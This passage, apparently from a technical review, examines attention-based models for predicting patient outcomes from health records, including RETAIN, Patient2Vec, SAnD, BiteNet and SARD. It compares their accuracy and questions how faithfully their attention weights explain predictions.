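| Recurrent encoder with simple attention | Weights from a small non-recurrent network | 0.862 |
| Recurrent encoder with recurrent attention | Weights from a second network, run backwards | 0.872 |
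| RETAIN | Separate visit vectors, recurrent α and β | 0.871 |

The standard error of each of the last four results is about 0.008, so the study's results can't be used to rank those four models. RETAIN lost no measurable accuracy by keeping its visit vectors simple. Its lead of eight points over logistic regression is well beyond chance, but not all of it comes from using the order of visits, because the network with one hidden layer scored 3.6 points higher than logistic regression with the same unordered counts.

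On a second task, predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, RETAIN did slightly worse than the plain recurrent network. Its top five predictions included 54.3% of the actual diagnoses on average, compared with 55.2% for the plain network.

RETAIN's accuracy in predicting heart failure has varied widely in later studies. *Neural-signature methods for structured EHR prediction* lists AUROCs of 0.951 on British records that included primary care, 0.769 on an American set with only diagnosis codes, and 0.822 on a much larger American set with 152,790 cases. Differences in patients and data sources make such figures hard to compare, according to the paper. On the larger American set, logistic regression reached 0.79, so RETAIN's advantage was about 0.03.

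### The worked patient case

Choi and colleagues illustrated the contributions with one patient from the test set who developed heart failure. The earlier visits concerned skin problems, including a benign growth and the removal of a lesion. Later visits recorded an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure, about twice the share of heart failure cases in the study. The recent heart codes contributed most to this prediction, and the skin codes contributed almost nothing.

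They then fed the model the same visits in reverse order, with the heart problems first and the skin problems last. The predicted risk fell to 9.0%. Logistic regression on counts would have given both versions the same risk, so the test shows that RETAIN uses the order of visits.

It also shows how much the weights can change the prediction. The reversed record has the same visits with the same codes, so the vectors vⱼ are the same, as are w and b. The fall in the risk score from −1.11 to −2.31 must therefore have come entirely through α and β. The chart of contributions shows shorter bars for the heart codes, but it has no bar for the order of the visits.

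A third version of the record was the original plus antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, two kinds of drug that doctors prescribe for an irregular heartbeat. The predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, and the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit shrank. Part of the drugs' effect on the score was therefore counted in the diseases' contributions.

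Choi and colleagues took this result to suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk of heart failure. The experiment can't support that, because it changed only the patient's record, not their treatment. A drug code also indicates that a doctor thought the patient was ill enough to need the drug, so it can raise the predicted risk instead. In *RetainVis*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018) trained a modified RETAIN on Korean insurance records and found that the heart drugs bisoprolol and carvedilol were among the codes with high contributions towards heart failure.

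### What holding the weights fixed leaves out

The contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the score for a given record. Deleting a code may not lower the score by that code's contribution, however, because both recurrent networks read the whole history, so the deletion can change the weights α and β on every visit. The drop would equal the contribution if α and β stayed the same, and Choi and colleagues state that they hold them fixed.

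In the two-visit example, the formula assigns 0.36 to the only code in visit A, so deleting that code with the weights held fixed would lower the score from 0.28 to −0.08. But rerunning the model on the shorter history can change the weights. Suppose visit B now gets an α of 0.9 and a β of 0.3. It then contributes 0.27, so the score falls by only 0.01.

The chart can also miss a code's influence. A furosemide code might contribute nothing itself but cause the second network to change β at the heart failure visit from −0.1 to 0.9. The chart would attribute the whole increase to heart failure, although there would have been no increase without the furosemide. Similarly, an absent code's contribution is always zero because xⱼₖ is zero, even if the model has learned to weight a diagnosis differently when the usual treatment is missing.

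Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, analysed the general problem. They consider models of the form

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

which look like a linear regression except that the coefficients θ depend on the input. RETAIN's risk score has this form, apart from the constant. They point out that if the coefficients can vary freely, such a model is almost as flexible as any deep network and no easier to interpret. The derivative shows why. When xₖ changes slightly, f changes at the rate

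θₖ + the sum over all inputs l of xₗ × (the rate at which θₗ changes with xₖ)

RETAIN's formula keeps only the first term. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a training penalty on the difference between the coefficients and the actual derivatives, so that the coefficients stay nearly constant for similar inputs. RETAIN is trained without this penalty. Even with it, the coefficients could still shift when a diagnosis is deleted, because deletion is not a slight change to the input.

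De Bois and colleagues conclude that their model doesn't use glucose readings more than an hour old, because the computed contributions of those readings are almost zero. But an old reading could still influence the forecast by changing the weights on recent ones. Blanking out the old readings and running the model again would test this.

The 2016 RETAIN model scored its whole test set in 0.63 seconds, so software could easily delete each code in turn, rerun the model, and show the change in the prediction next to the code's contribution. If the two numbers differed greatly, a doctor would know that the code acts mainly through the attention weights. Deletion can mislead when a code is repeated or when removing it leaves an unnatural history, but it does include the code's effect on the attention weights, which the contribution formula omits.

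Kwon and colleagues built a tool that lets a user add or remove codes or move a visit to another date, and then runs the whole model again. The user can also ask for a code's contribution to be larger, and the software retrains the model accordingly. In the original RETAIN, this retraining would also change the attention weights, because the same embeddings feed both the weights and the output. Kwon and colleagues therefore gave their version, RetainEX, two separate embedding matrices. It reached an AUROC of 0.954 for heart failure, against 0.905 for RETAIN on the same data. They attribute the gain to the second matrix and the added time intervals, but RetainEX also processes the visits in both directions, which may account for some of it.

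Retraining the model to match a user's requests is risky. In the case study, the model initially gave a heart failure patient a predicted risk of only 7.6%. The user deleted the patient's injuries and related drugs, moved some visits closer together and asked for larger contributions from hypertension, aspirin and two other codes. The predicted risk rose to 60%. But the user already knew the diagnosis, and the case study doesn't show that the revised contributions were more accurate. The project's two medical experts also preferred a tool that picks out a few important points, and one said that showing a contribution for every code gives a busy doctor one more thing to check.

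### Do the explanations stay the same when the training changes?

Wanyan, Honarvar and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Critical Event Prediction in COVID-19 Patients*, trained RETAIN to predict death among COVID-19 patients at five New York hospitals. They then removed some of the deceased patients from the data, which reduced the share of deaths from 23% to 7%, and retrained it. With the usual training objective, the importance score for blood oxygen, which they calculated from the contributions, dropped from 0.26 to 0.09. With a contrastive objective, which also pulls together the vectors of patients with the same outcome, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.35.

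Blood oxygen was still just as relevant to COVID-19, but the model had become worse. Its AUROC for deaths within 24 hours fell from 0.92 to 0.86 under the usual objective, and only from 0.92 to 0.91 under the contrastive one. The lower importance may accurately describe the worse model. Contributions can therefore describe a model correctly and still mislead a doctor who reads them as facts about the disease.

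In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) described a related weakness, arguing that attention weights learned only from outcomes can emphasize the wrong inputs. They modified RETAIN to estimate the uncertainty of each weight, and reported that the resulting attention agreed well with clinicians' interpretations. This agreement is evidence that the weights are plausible explanations, but it does not show what the model used.

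### Chain-of-Influence and RETAIN's even weights

*Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) compares RETAIN with Li and Padman's own model at predicting which patients with chronic kidney disease would progress to kidney failure. The data covered eight visits, three months apart, for 1,422 patients, 86 of whom progressed. RETAIN spread its attention fairly evenly, with an average weight of about 0.09 on the second visit and 0.22 on the last, where equal shares would be 0.125. Their model put little weight on the early middle visits and about 0.29 on each of the last two. Its weights need not sum to 1, so the two sets of figures are not strictly on the same scale. The kidney specialists they worked with thought this model's sharper pattern made clinical sense.

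Averages can hide differences between patients. *No Black Box Anymore* (2025), which also compared RETAIN with a newer model on kidney disease, found that RETAIN's weights rose somewhat more steeply towards the last visits in patients who progressed to kidney failure than in those who did not. Visits with equal weights can also contribute different amounts to the prediction. A visit with a weight of 0.09 can still dominate if its β and the embeddings of its codes are large enough.

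Chain-of-Influence computes α and β much as RETAIN does but adds transformer layers between them, so measurements at different visits can affect one another. To trace a path from one measurement to a later one, it multiplies the first measurement's contribution, the average attention between the two visits, and the second measurement's contribution. On the kidney data, the model had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.930 for RETAIN. For deaths in intensive care in MIMIC-IV, it had an AUROC of 0.950, compared with RETAIN's 0.944.

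Unlike RETAIN, this model doesn't split its prediction exactly into contributions from each code, because it has extra layers. Its contribution formula multiplies α, β, the embedding and the input value, but ignores the transformer layers and the final classifier. The contributions therefore don't add up to the risk score, and their signs may not match the direction of the effect.

Li and Padman tested whether the rankings were faithful. They blanked out one visit at a time and measured the change in the risk score. On the kidney data, removing the visit with the most attention moved the score by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.17 for a middle-ranked visit and 0.08 for a low-ranked one. Removing the highest-ranked measurement from all visits moved it by 0.51, compared with 0.11 for a low-ranked one. This is good evidence that the model's rankings reflect what it uses, and the original RETAIN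 study had no such test. But Li and Padman tested only their own model. RETAIN's flatter weights might be a poor guide to its predictions, or RETAIN might in fact use all eight visits. Running the same deletions on RETAIN would help to decide between these explanations, as would testing it on artificial data in which the deciding observation is known.

RETAIN is still used as a component of larger systems. *RePrompT* (2026) connects it to a large language model, and *RASPER* (2026) uses it to encode medical codes in a system that also summarises clinical notes. In both, RETAIN outputs a vector representing the patient, and not a risk score. The contribution formula depends on a last step that only multiplies and adds, so it can't calculate how much each code adds to a prediction that a language model makes from that vector.

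## Patient2Vec and SAnD: fitting attention to visits, time gaps and long histories

RETAIN gives attention weights to whole visits and adds up the codes inside each one. Between 2017 and 2020, other researchers adapted the two main forms of self-attention to patient records more directly. Patient2Vec kept attention pooling over a recurrent encoder but weighted events first and then periods of time. SAnD replaced the recurrent encoder with the transformer's pairwise self-attention.

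### How a record differs from a sentence

The events in a visit have no order, unlike the words in a sentence. Peng, Long and colleagues (2019) point out in *Temporal Self-Attention Network for Medical Concept Embedding* that pairwise self-attention suits such events well, because it ignores order unless the developer adds information about position. Ignoring order is a defect across visits, because a heart attack before a drug means something different from one after it.

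Sentences follow one another without time gaps, but the gaps between patient visits vary widely. Wornow and colleagues found that their models' Brier score, which measures error in predicted probabilities, was 14% worse for patients with the most irregular records than for those with the most regular.

Patient records are also far longer than sentences. With clinical notes included, a single record can exceed 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads), according to *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026).

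Finally, the outcomes are rare. Attention weights are learned only from prediction errors, so a few positive cases provide little information about which events matter. Basu trained a network to predict high blood potassium, which occurred in 2.4% of cases. The network learned a separate factor for each event, which controlled how strongly the model suppressed that event. Its AUROC was 0.500, the same as guessing. Giving the positive cases more weight in training raised the AUROC by about 11 points, but a simpler model with one factor for all events still did slightly better.

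### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a record has n events, and one relevant event has a score s points above all the others, which are tied. Softmax gives the relevant event a weight of

eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

The same lead is worth much less in a long record than in a short one.

| Events in the record | Weight with no lead (plain averaging) | Weight with a lead of 3 | Weight with a lead of 7 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.5 |
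|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.996 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 9.2 |

With 1,000 events, a lead of 3 gives the relevant event twenty times the weight it would get from averaging, but the other 999 events still supply 98% of the summary. A weight of 0.02 would hardly be visible on a heat map, yet the event could still determine the prediction, because the last layer can multiply whatever is distinctive about its hidden state by a large factor. In a long record, a small weight is therefore poor evidence that an event didn't matter.

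Dilution also slows learning. A small change in an event's score changes the summary in proportion to the event's current weight. At the start of training, every weight is near 0.001, so the prediction error provides little information about which scores to raise.

Copied entries further reduce the weight on an event that appears once. If staff have entered a chronic diagnosis 40 times among the 1,000 events, and each copy has a lead of 3, each copy gets a weight of only 0.011, but together the copies get 0.46 and dominate the summary.

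Several hops help when several events matter. If two events each have a lead of 7 in a single hop, each gets a weight of 0.34. If each has its own hop, the weights rise to 0.52, and the classifier can treat their separate summaries differently. Each hop still needs a lead of about 7, so extra hops reduce competition among relevant events more than they reduce dilution by irrelevant ones.

A hierarchy applies softmax to shorter lists, which helps only if the model can identify both the right event and the right group. Suppose the 1,000 events are divided into 40 groups of 25. An event with a lead of 3 within its group gets 0.46 of the group's weight. If the group also has a lead of 3 over the other groups, the group gets 0.34 of the total weight, and the event's overall share is 0.46 × 0.34, or about 0.16, eight times its share without groups. If the group has no lead, the event's share is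 only 0.011, less than the 0.02 it would have had without groups.

Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. In the example above, the relevant event would get all the weight if its score exceeded every other score by at least 1, however long the record. The paper presents this selection as more compact and interpretable, particularly for long sentences. Entmax is a family of functions that includes softmax, sparsemax and functions between them. *MeSIN* (2021), a system that recommends drugs, applies entmax within each visit, which gives some laboratory results a weight of exactly zero.

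When an event's attention weight is zero, small changes to its score don't affect the prediction. If the model wrongly discards an event early in training, the prediction error therefore doesn't directly correct the mistake. An event with zero weight may still have influenced the prediction, because a recurrent encoder may have copied its information into a neighbouring hidden state.

Dilution remains a problem for current language models. Vasylenko and Pitorro (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, made entmax adjustable, and on some artificial tasks their models handled sequences up to 1,000 times longer than those in training. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplying all scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of items, n. This makes sense because the lead needed for half the weight is the natural logarithm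 of n − 1, as the last column of the table shows, and the scaled lead grows at about the same rate. The paper's other remedy is to shortlist documents before applying softmax.

Basu tested a transformer for patient records that computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other, which largely cancels the weight common to both. Compared with standard attention, it raised AUROC by 6.1 points for predicting anaemia and 4.2 points for predicting high potassium. The weights can be negative, so they no longer look like shares of credit.

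### Patient2Vec: events, then windows

*Patient2Vec* (Zhang, Kowsari and colleagues, 2018) predicts hospital admission from one year of a patient's record. It divides the year into four 90-day windows, which turns irregular visits into an evenly spaced sequence. A window may contain several visits or none.

The model first gives each medical code a vector of 100 numbers. It learns these with word2vec, a method from language processing that here trains each code's vector to predict the other codes in the same visit. Within window t, the weight of code j is

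αₜⱼ = tanh(w · vₜⱼ + b)

where vₜⱼ is the code's vector, and w and b are learned. The vector for the window is the sum of its code vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

A bidirectional recurrent network then reads the four window vectors and produces a hidden state for each. Three attention hops, each with its own softmax weights over the windows, produce three summaries of the year. The model joins these to the patient's age, sex and history of hospital admission, and a final layer computes the risk.

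The second stage closely follows the 2017 sentence design, with windows in place of words. It uses the same kind of pooling over a bidirectional encoder and the same penalty for redundant hops, but computes each score from the hidden state without the intermediate tanh layer.

The first stage computes its weights with tanh instead of softmax, so they lie between −1 and 1 and don't sum to 1. This avoids dilution, because codes in a crowded window don't divide a fixed total. But the weights can't be read as shares of a total, and a negative weight reverses the code's vector.

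The formula contains only the code's own vector and parameters shared by all patients, so a given code always gets the same weight, whoever the patient is and whatever else is in the window. Zhang and colleagues describe the weights as personalised, but only the window weights can adapt to the patient.

The window weights have the same mixing problem as attention weights over any recurrent encoder. The woman with diabetes in the earlier example had two visits in the first 90 days of her record and none the rest of that year. Three of her four windows would be empty, but their hidden states could still carry information from the first, so a large weight on an empty window might reflect her diabetes. This is probably common, since fewer than a quarter of the patients had more than four visits in the year.

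### Data and results

The data came from the University of Virginia Health System and covered 2.3 million visits by 473,915 patients over 75 months. The model used the first year of each patient's record to predict whether the patient would be admitted to hospital at any time after the first 18 months. The six months in between were left out so that the model had to predict early. The final dataset had 8,841 patients who were later admitted and 89,101 who were not.

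Zhang and colleagues excluded patients whose number of distinct codes in a window was above the 95th percentile, so the results don't show how the method handles very full records. Selecting the relevant events is hardest for these patients, and many of them are probably among the sickest.

They trained each model 20 times. The table gives the average AUROC on the 20% of patients held out for testing.

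| Model | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Counts of code groups over the year | 0.721 |
| RETAIN | Counts of code groups per window | 0.663 |
| Bidirectional recurrent network | Counts of code groups per window | 0.768 |
| Bidirectional recurrent network | Code vectors per window | 0.788 |
| Patient2Vec | Code vectors per window, with both stages of weights | 0.799 |

The last two rows give the fairest test of the weights, with a gain of 0.011. The standard deviation between runs was 0.005 for both models, so the gain is probably real but small. Replacing counts of code groups with code vectors improved the result by almost twice as much. RETAIN's result is odd because it did worse than logistic regression here but beat it by eight points in its original study. RETAIN also used counts of code groups instead of code vectors, so the table is weak evidence about which attention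 design is better.

Patient2Vec flagged 76.9% of the patients who were later admitted and correctly left 69.4% of the others unflagged. Only 9% of patients were admitted, so about four in five of the patients it flagged were not admitted.

### What the Patient2Vec team read from the weights

Zhang and colleagues drew heat maps for two patients. Patient A was a 77-year-old man with a predicted risk of 96.4%, who went into hospital with heart failure seven months after the observed year. The last window had the largest weight. Within it, the highest-weighted entries included coronary disease and irregular heartbeat, but also operations on the nose, mouth or throat. The researchers noted that the heart conditions had high weights throughout the year and that this agreed with the medical literature. The formula largely guarantees such consistency, because each code's weight is fixed. (The heat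 maps show groups of related codes, so a group's weight can vary somewhat.)

Patient B, aged 64, was admitted with a blocked artery in the brain 13 months after the observed year. His second window had the largest weight and his last a small one. The researchers explained the small weight by noting that the last window contained back problems, other bone disease and fatigue, which have little to do with a blocked artery. But back problems were also among the highest-weighted entries in the second window, along with eyelid procedures, so the researchers seem to have fitted their explanation to the weights afterwards.

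They also listed the code groups with the highest weights among all admitted patients. High blood pressure ranked first among the diagnoses and back problems third. The procedures included stitching skin and eyelid surgery. For patients admitted with heart failure, the top three groups were heart failure, coronary disease and irregular heartbeat. For septicaemia (blood poisoning), they were high blood pressure, diabetes and abnormal blood fats, which are common in any group of older patients. They gave no matching list for patients who stayed out of hospital, so a reader can't tell whether these code groups distinguish admitted patients from the rest.

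The paper reports how each patient's risk would change if he were female, ten years older, or had a different admission history. For patient A, none of these changes moved the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. The paper doesn't report the same kind of test on the events, such as removing the coronary disease and recomputing the risk, which would have checked the heat map directly.

### SAnD: attention without recurrence

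Recurrent networks are slow because they must process a sequence one step at a time. In *Attend and Diagnose*, Song, Rajan and colleagues (2017) wanted to avoid this, and their model, SAnD (Simply Attend and Diagnose), can process all the steps at once. It uses regular measurements from intensive care instead of medical codes, with 76 numbers at each time step.

The model turns each step's measurements into a vector and adds a position code, a learned vector that depends only on the step's place in the sequence. Self-attention then compares each step with earlier steps to compute a weight for each of them. A mask excludes later steps and can also limit how far back the comparisons go. Each layer does this eight times in parallel with different parameters.

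The mask also limits dilution. If a step can use only the previous 24 steps, a score lead of about 3.1 is enough to give one of them half the weight, even in a very long stay. A limit of 24 steps worked well for predicting imminent death and length of stay. Identifying a patient's conditions from a list of 25 required a longer limit, with results improving up to about 96 steps.

SAnD summarises the sequence with dense interpolation instead of attention pooling. It adds the step vectors into a fixed number of slots, weighting them by position. With five steps and three slots, the first step has a weight of 0.75 in the first slot and 0.04 in the third slot, while the last step has weights of 0.11 and 1 in those slots. These weights are the same for every patient, so the final summary has no learned weights that could indicate which moments mattered.

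Song and colleagues tested the model on four standard tasks from MIMIC-III, using 42,276 stays by 33,798 patients. In the table, AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, often used for rare outcomes. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positive cases, which is 0.042 for death within 24 hours. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

| Task | Measure | Logistic regression | LSTM | SAnD |
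|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify 25 conditions | Average AUROC | 0.741 | 0.770 | 0.766 |
| Death in hospital | AUROC | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.857 |
| Death within 24 hours | AUROC | 0.870 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Death within 24 hours | AUPRC | 0.213 | 0.298 | 0.316 |
| Remaining length of stay | Kappa | 0.402 | 0.427 | 0.429 |

SAnD was about as accurate as the LSTM. The test set for death in hospital had 3,236 stays, about 13% of which ended in death, so the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.01, several times the difference between the two models. SAnD's clearest gain was in AUPRC for death within 24 hours. Its main advantage was that it could train faster.

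The paper shows no weights for individual patients. Its best model for predicting death in hospital had four layers, so a stay of 24 time steps would produce nearly 9,000 weights, which would have to be combined into one number per step.

Attention pooling also made little difference on the same benchmark. Sousa, Pereira and Soares (2020), in *Improving Irregularly Sampled Time Series Learning with Dense Descriptors of Time*, added the 2017 sentence design with eight hops to an LSTM. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.851 with attention and 0.855 without it. It reached 0.856 when they added a code for the actual time of each measurement, calculated from sine and cosine functions. These differences are too small to rank the models and provide no evidence that attention alone improved the predictions.

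### Putting the time gap into the weights

A position code tells the model that one visit came third and another fourth, but not whether a week or a decade separated them. TeSAN, the 2019 model by Peng and colleagues, puts the gap directly into the attention score. For events i and j, the score is

f(i, j) = W σ(W₁cᵢ + W₂cⱼ + W₃e(Δ) + b₁) + b

Here cᵢ and cⱼ are the events' vectors, Δ is the number of days between them, and e(Δ) is a learned vector for that number of days. σ is a fixed non-linear function, and the other letters are learned parameters. Two diagnoses ten days apart can therefore get different weights from the same two diagnoses ten years apart. The formula produces a separate score for every coordinate of the vectors, so each pair of events has many weights.

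TeSAN uses these weights to learn vectors for medical codes, which a recurrent network then uses to predict death in hospital. On MIMIC-III, the AUROC was 0.806 with both the events and the gap in the score, 0.781 with the events alone and 0.778 with the gap alone. These results are weaker evidence for including time than they appear, because the 46,520 patients had only 58,976 visits, so at least 73% of patients must have had a single visit and no gap between visits to encode. The gain must have come from the remaining patients, from their effect on the code vectors, or from chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would rule out chance.

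*BiteNet* (Peng, Long and colleagues, 2020) uses time differently. It pools the codes in each visit, adds a learned vector for the number of days since the patient's first visit, and then applies pairwise self-attention and a second stage of pooling to the visits. Time can influence the weights over visits because it enters each visit's vector before the model computes them. Peng, Long and colleagues tested the model only on patients with at least two visits.

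Removing the time vectors lowered BiteNet's AUPRC for readmission within 30 days from 0.327 to 0.292 when it used only diagnoses, and from 0.336 to 0.311 when it also used procedures. *Self-Attention Enhanced Patient Journey Understanding in Healthcare System* (Peng, Long and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related model whose AUPRC fell by only 0.013 and 0.005 on the same data. BiteNet learns a separate vector for each day over 11 years, about 4,000 in all, from some 12,000 return visits, so many of these vectors must be learned from very few examples. The sine and cosine codes that Sousa and colleagues used need no training and change smoothly from one time to the next.

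In the same comparison, SAnD was the least accurate of the seven models at predicting the next visit's diagnoses. Its precision across the five diagnosis categories it ranked most likely was 61.8%, compared with 63.3% for a plain recurrent network and 66.2% for BiteNet. This suggests that a design for regular measurements doesn't transfer easily to coded visits, although other researchers had to adapt and tune SAnD for a task it wasn't built for.

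The BiteNet paper also interprets the attention weights for two patients. For the first, the visit with the largest weight contained end-stage kidney disease, which the researchers say would obviously cause repeated readmissions. For the second, they say the diagnoses in the highest-weighted visit "reveal the cause": long-term use of insulin and high cholesterol. Kidney failure is a convincing reason for readmission, but high cholesterol rarely causes one within 30 days. The paper on the related model gives the same interpretations for both patients. Neither paper reports removing the highlighted visit or diagnosis to see whether the prediction changed.

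### "Family Communication" and the list of top events

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Representations of Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, applied a hierarchy to much fuller records. Their MIMIC-III data for predicting death contained 24,301 hospital episodes, averaging about 835 events each. Fixed windows would treat a busy hour and a quiet day alike, so their software sets the boundaries separately for each patient. It divides the events into at most 32 groups, keeping the longest time span of any group as short as possible.

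Softmax weights combine the events in each group into one vector, and the recurrent network reads these vectors in order. Each event's score depends on the event and on the network's hidden state after the previous group, so unlike in Patient2Vec, the same event can get different weights in different patients. A second set of softmax weights combines the network's hidden states.

The weights clearly helped in predicting death within 24 hours, for which the full model had an AUPRC of 0.748. Averaging the events in each group instead of weighting them lowered this to 0.640, and removing the weights over groups lowered it to 0.718. For admission to intensive care, however, removing either set of weights lowered the AUPRC by less than 0.005.

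To find out which events mattered, Liu and colleagues took the median attention weight of each type of event and listed the highest.

| Predicting death | Median weight | Predicting intensive care admission | Median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 0.997 | Blood pH | 0.9998 |
| Scan of the lower spine | 0.990 | Vancomycin (an antibiotic) | 0.9995 |
| A waveform reading, "overshoot" | 0.971 | Haematocrit (share of red cells in blood) | 0.997 |
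| Heart rhythm | 0.970 | Sedimentation rate (a sign of inflammation) | 0.989 |
| Pain around the navel | 0.967 | Daily weight | 0.985 |
| Family communication | 0.952 | Total bilirubin (a liver test) | 0.983 |

The researchers suggested that doctors may overlook family communication as a predictor of death. But each of these numbers is a share of one group's weight, not of the whole record, so an event alone in its group gets a weight of exactly 1, whatever its score. The 835 events are split into 32 groups, an average of about 26 per group. However, the software limits how much time a group covers, not how many events it contains, so a quiet period can produce a very small group. Some events may be on the list because staff tend to record them when little else is happening.

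The list also leaves out the groups' weights. An event with 0.95 of its group's weight contributes little if the group has a weight of 0.01. Multiplying the two weights would give a better estimate of the event's share. Liu and colleagues showed that weighting events improves predictions of death, but they didn't remove the listed events to test whether they were responsible.

Family communication may well predict death because staff often speak to relatives when they expect a patient to die. Like a blood sample taken at an unusual hour, the entry reflects the staff's judgement. The model makes its prediction 24 hours before the outcome, when staff may already expect the death. If so, showing doctors this entry as a reason for the prediction would only repeat what they already believe.

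## SARD: self-attention on years of insurance claims

An insurer that wants to offer palliative care before a patient dies, or to prevent an operation, needs months of notice. *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation* (Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues, 2020) introduced SARD ("Self Attention with Reverse Distillation"), a model meant to predict outcomes three to nine months ahead from years of insurance claims.

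### Why linear models were hard to beat

At such distances, the best published models were often linear ones with hand-built features. Kodialam and colleagues built a strong one as a baseline. Its features record whether each medical code appears in each of five periods ending on the prediction date (1 if it does, 0 if not). If the prediction date is 1 January 2023, the heart failure that the woman in the earlier table had in November 2022 counts in a 90-day period, but her mammogram from June 2021 counts only in periods of about 19 months or more.

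With 37,004 codes, this gives about 185,000 features. Training penalises large coefficients, which sets most of them to zero, and the linear model for death kept only 106 features. A neural network must learn which events matter from the same data with much less guidance.

The data came from a large American insurer and covered 121,593 patients on Medicare Advantage, a form of health insurance mainly for people over 65. The average patient had 175 visits over 7.4 years. The codes covered diagnoses, drugs, procedures and the specialties of the doctors seen. Kodialam and colleagues used records up to the end of 2016 to predict three outcomes between April and September 2017: death (1.8% of patients), surgery (57.8%) and admission to hospital (8.5%). They excluded patients who had the outcome from January to March 2017. The training set contained fewer than 2,000 deaths.

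### From codes to one prediction

SARD gives each code a vector of 300 numbers and adds up the vectors of all the codes in a visit. It then adds a time vector, computed with sine and cosine functions from the number of days between the visit and the prediction date. SARD caps this number at 365 because the cap improved the results, so visits two and six years before the prediction date get the same time vector.

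Two layers of pairwise self-attention, with two sets of weights each, then mix information between visits. SARD uses the 512 most recent visits, which cover the complete history of 96% of patients. BEHRT, the earlier transformer on which Kodialam and colleagues based their design, takes individual codes as input rather than visits. In their version of BEHRT, 512 codes covered the complete history of only 57% of patients.

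The last step uses ten learned vectors as detectors. SARD takes the dot product of each detector with every visit's vector and keeps the highest value across all visits. It maps the ten results to values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a risk. Because this is max pooling rather than attention pooling, at most ten visits contribute directly to the last layer.

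### Reverse distillation, step by step

Kodialam and colleagues first trained the linear model on the true outcomes, then trained SARD to reproduce the linear model's outputs, and finally continued training SARD on the true outcomes. The second step reverses ordinary distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one.

Let g(x) be the linear model's output for patient x and f(x) be SARD's. The imitation stage minimises the average over patients of

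−c g(x) log f(x) − (1 − g(x)) log(1 − f(x))

where c is the number of patients without the outcome for each patient with it, about 55 for death. The last stage uses the same formula with the true outcome, 1 or 0, in place of g(x). Kodialam and colleagues also tried keeping some of the imitation term in the last stage, but the best setting for its strength was always zero. The linear model therefore only provides a starting point.

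The imitation stage helps because the linear model's outputs contain more information than the outcomes. Suppose two patients both survived, and the linear model predicted risks of 0.02 and 0.40 for them. The imitation stage trains SARD to separate these patients even though their outcomes are the same.

If c were 1, the formula would be smallest when f(x) equals g(x). With c at 55, the best f(x) is 55g(x) / (55g(x) + 1 − g(x)), which keeps patients in the same order but raises the outputs. For example, when g(x) is 0.02, the best f(x) is about 0.53. SARD's outputs therefore can't be read as literal probabilities. In the validation data, a quarter of the patients who survived scored above 0.34.

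Kodialam and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large SARD could reproduce the linear model exactly, but the proof does not guarantee that training will find such a solution. After the imitation stage, the two models' scores for death had a rank correlation of 0.897 on patients held out from training, so SARD had learned something close to the linear model's rule rather than just memorising its outputs.

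### How much comes from attention?

| Model | Death | Surgery | Hospital admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.834 | 0.792 | 0.731 |
| RETAIN | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.725 |
| BEHRT | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.712 |
| BEHRT with reverse distillation | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.737 |
| SARD without reverse distillation | 0.850 | 0.827 | 0.727 |
| SARD | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.743 |

These are AUROCs on 19,319 test patients. RETAIN did worse than the linear model on two of the three outcomes, as did SARD without reverse distillation on hospital admission. The full SARD did best on all three, with a statistically significant lead over the closest baseline on each. It also outperformed the linear model when Kodialam and colleagues applied both to later dates. For predictions made in July 2018, SARD's AUROC for death was 0.845, compared with 0.828 for the linear model.

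The researchers replaced parts of SARD one at a time to find out which ones mattered. One version has no mixing between visits, so each visit's vector goes straight to the detectors. Another replaces the detectors with a summing head, which adds up all the visit vectors.

| Version | Reverse distillation | Death | Surgery | Hospital admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention (SARD) | yes | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.743 |
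| Self-attention (SARD) | no | 0.850 | 0.827 | 0.727 |
| Recurrent network | yes | 0.855 | 0.828 | 0.741 |
| Recurrent network | no | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| No mixing between visits | yes | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| No mixing between visits | no | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.732 |
| Self-attention, summing head | yes | 0.842 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Self-attention, summing head | no | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.720 |

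With reverse distillation, self-attention added 1.5 points for surgery compared with no mixing, but only 0.3 for death and 0.2 for hospital admission. Reverse distillation added 1.6 points for hospital admission, 0.6 for death and 0.4 for surgery. The detectors mattered most for death, where they added 1.4 points over summing. A recurrent network with the same training came within 0.3 points of self-attention on every outcome.

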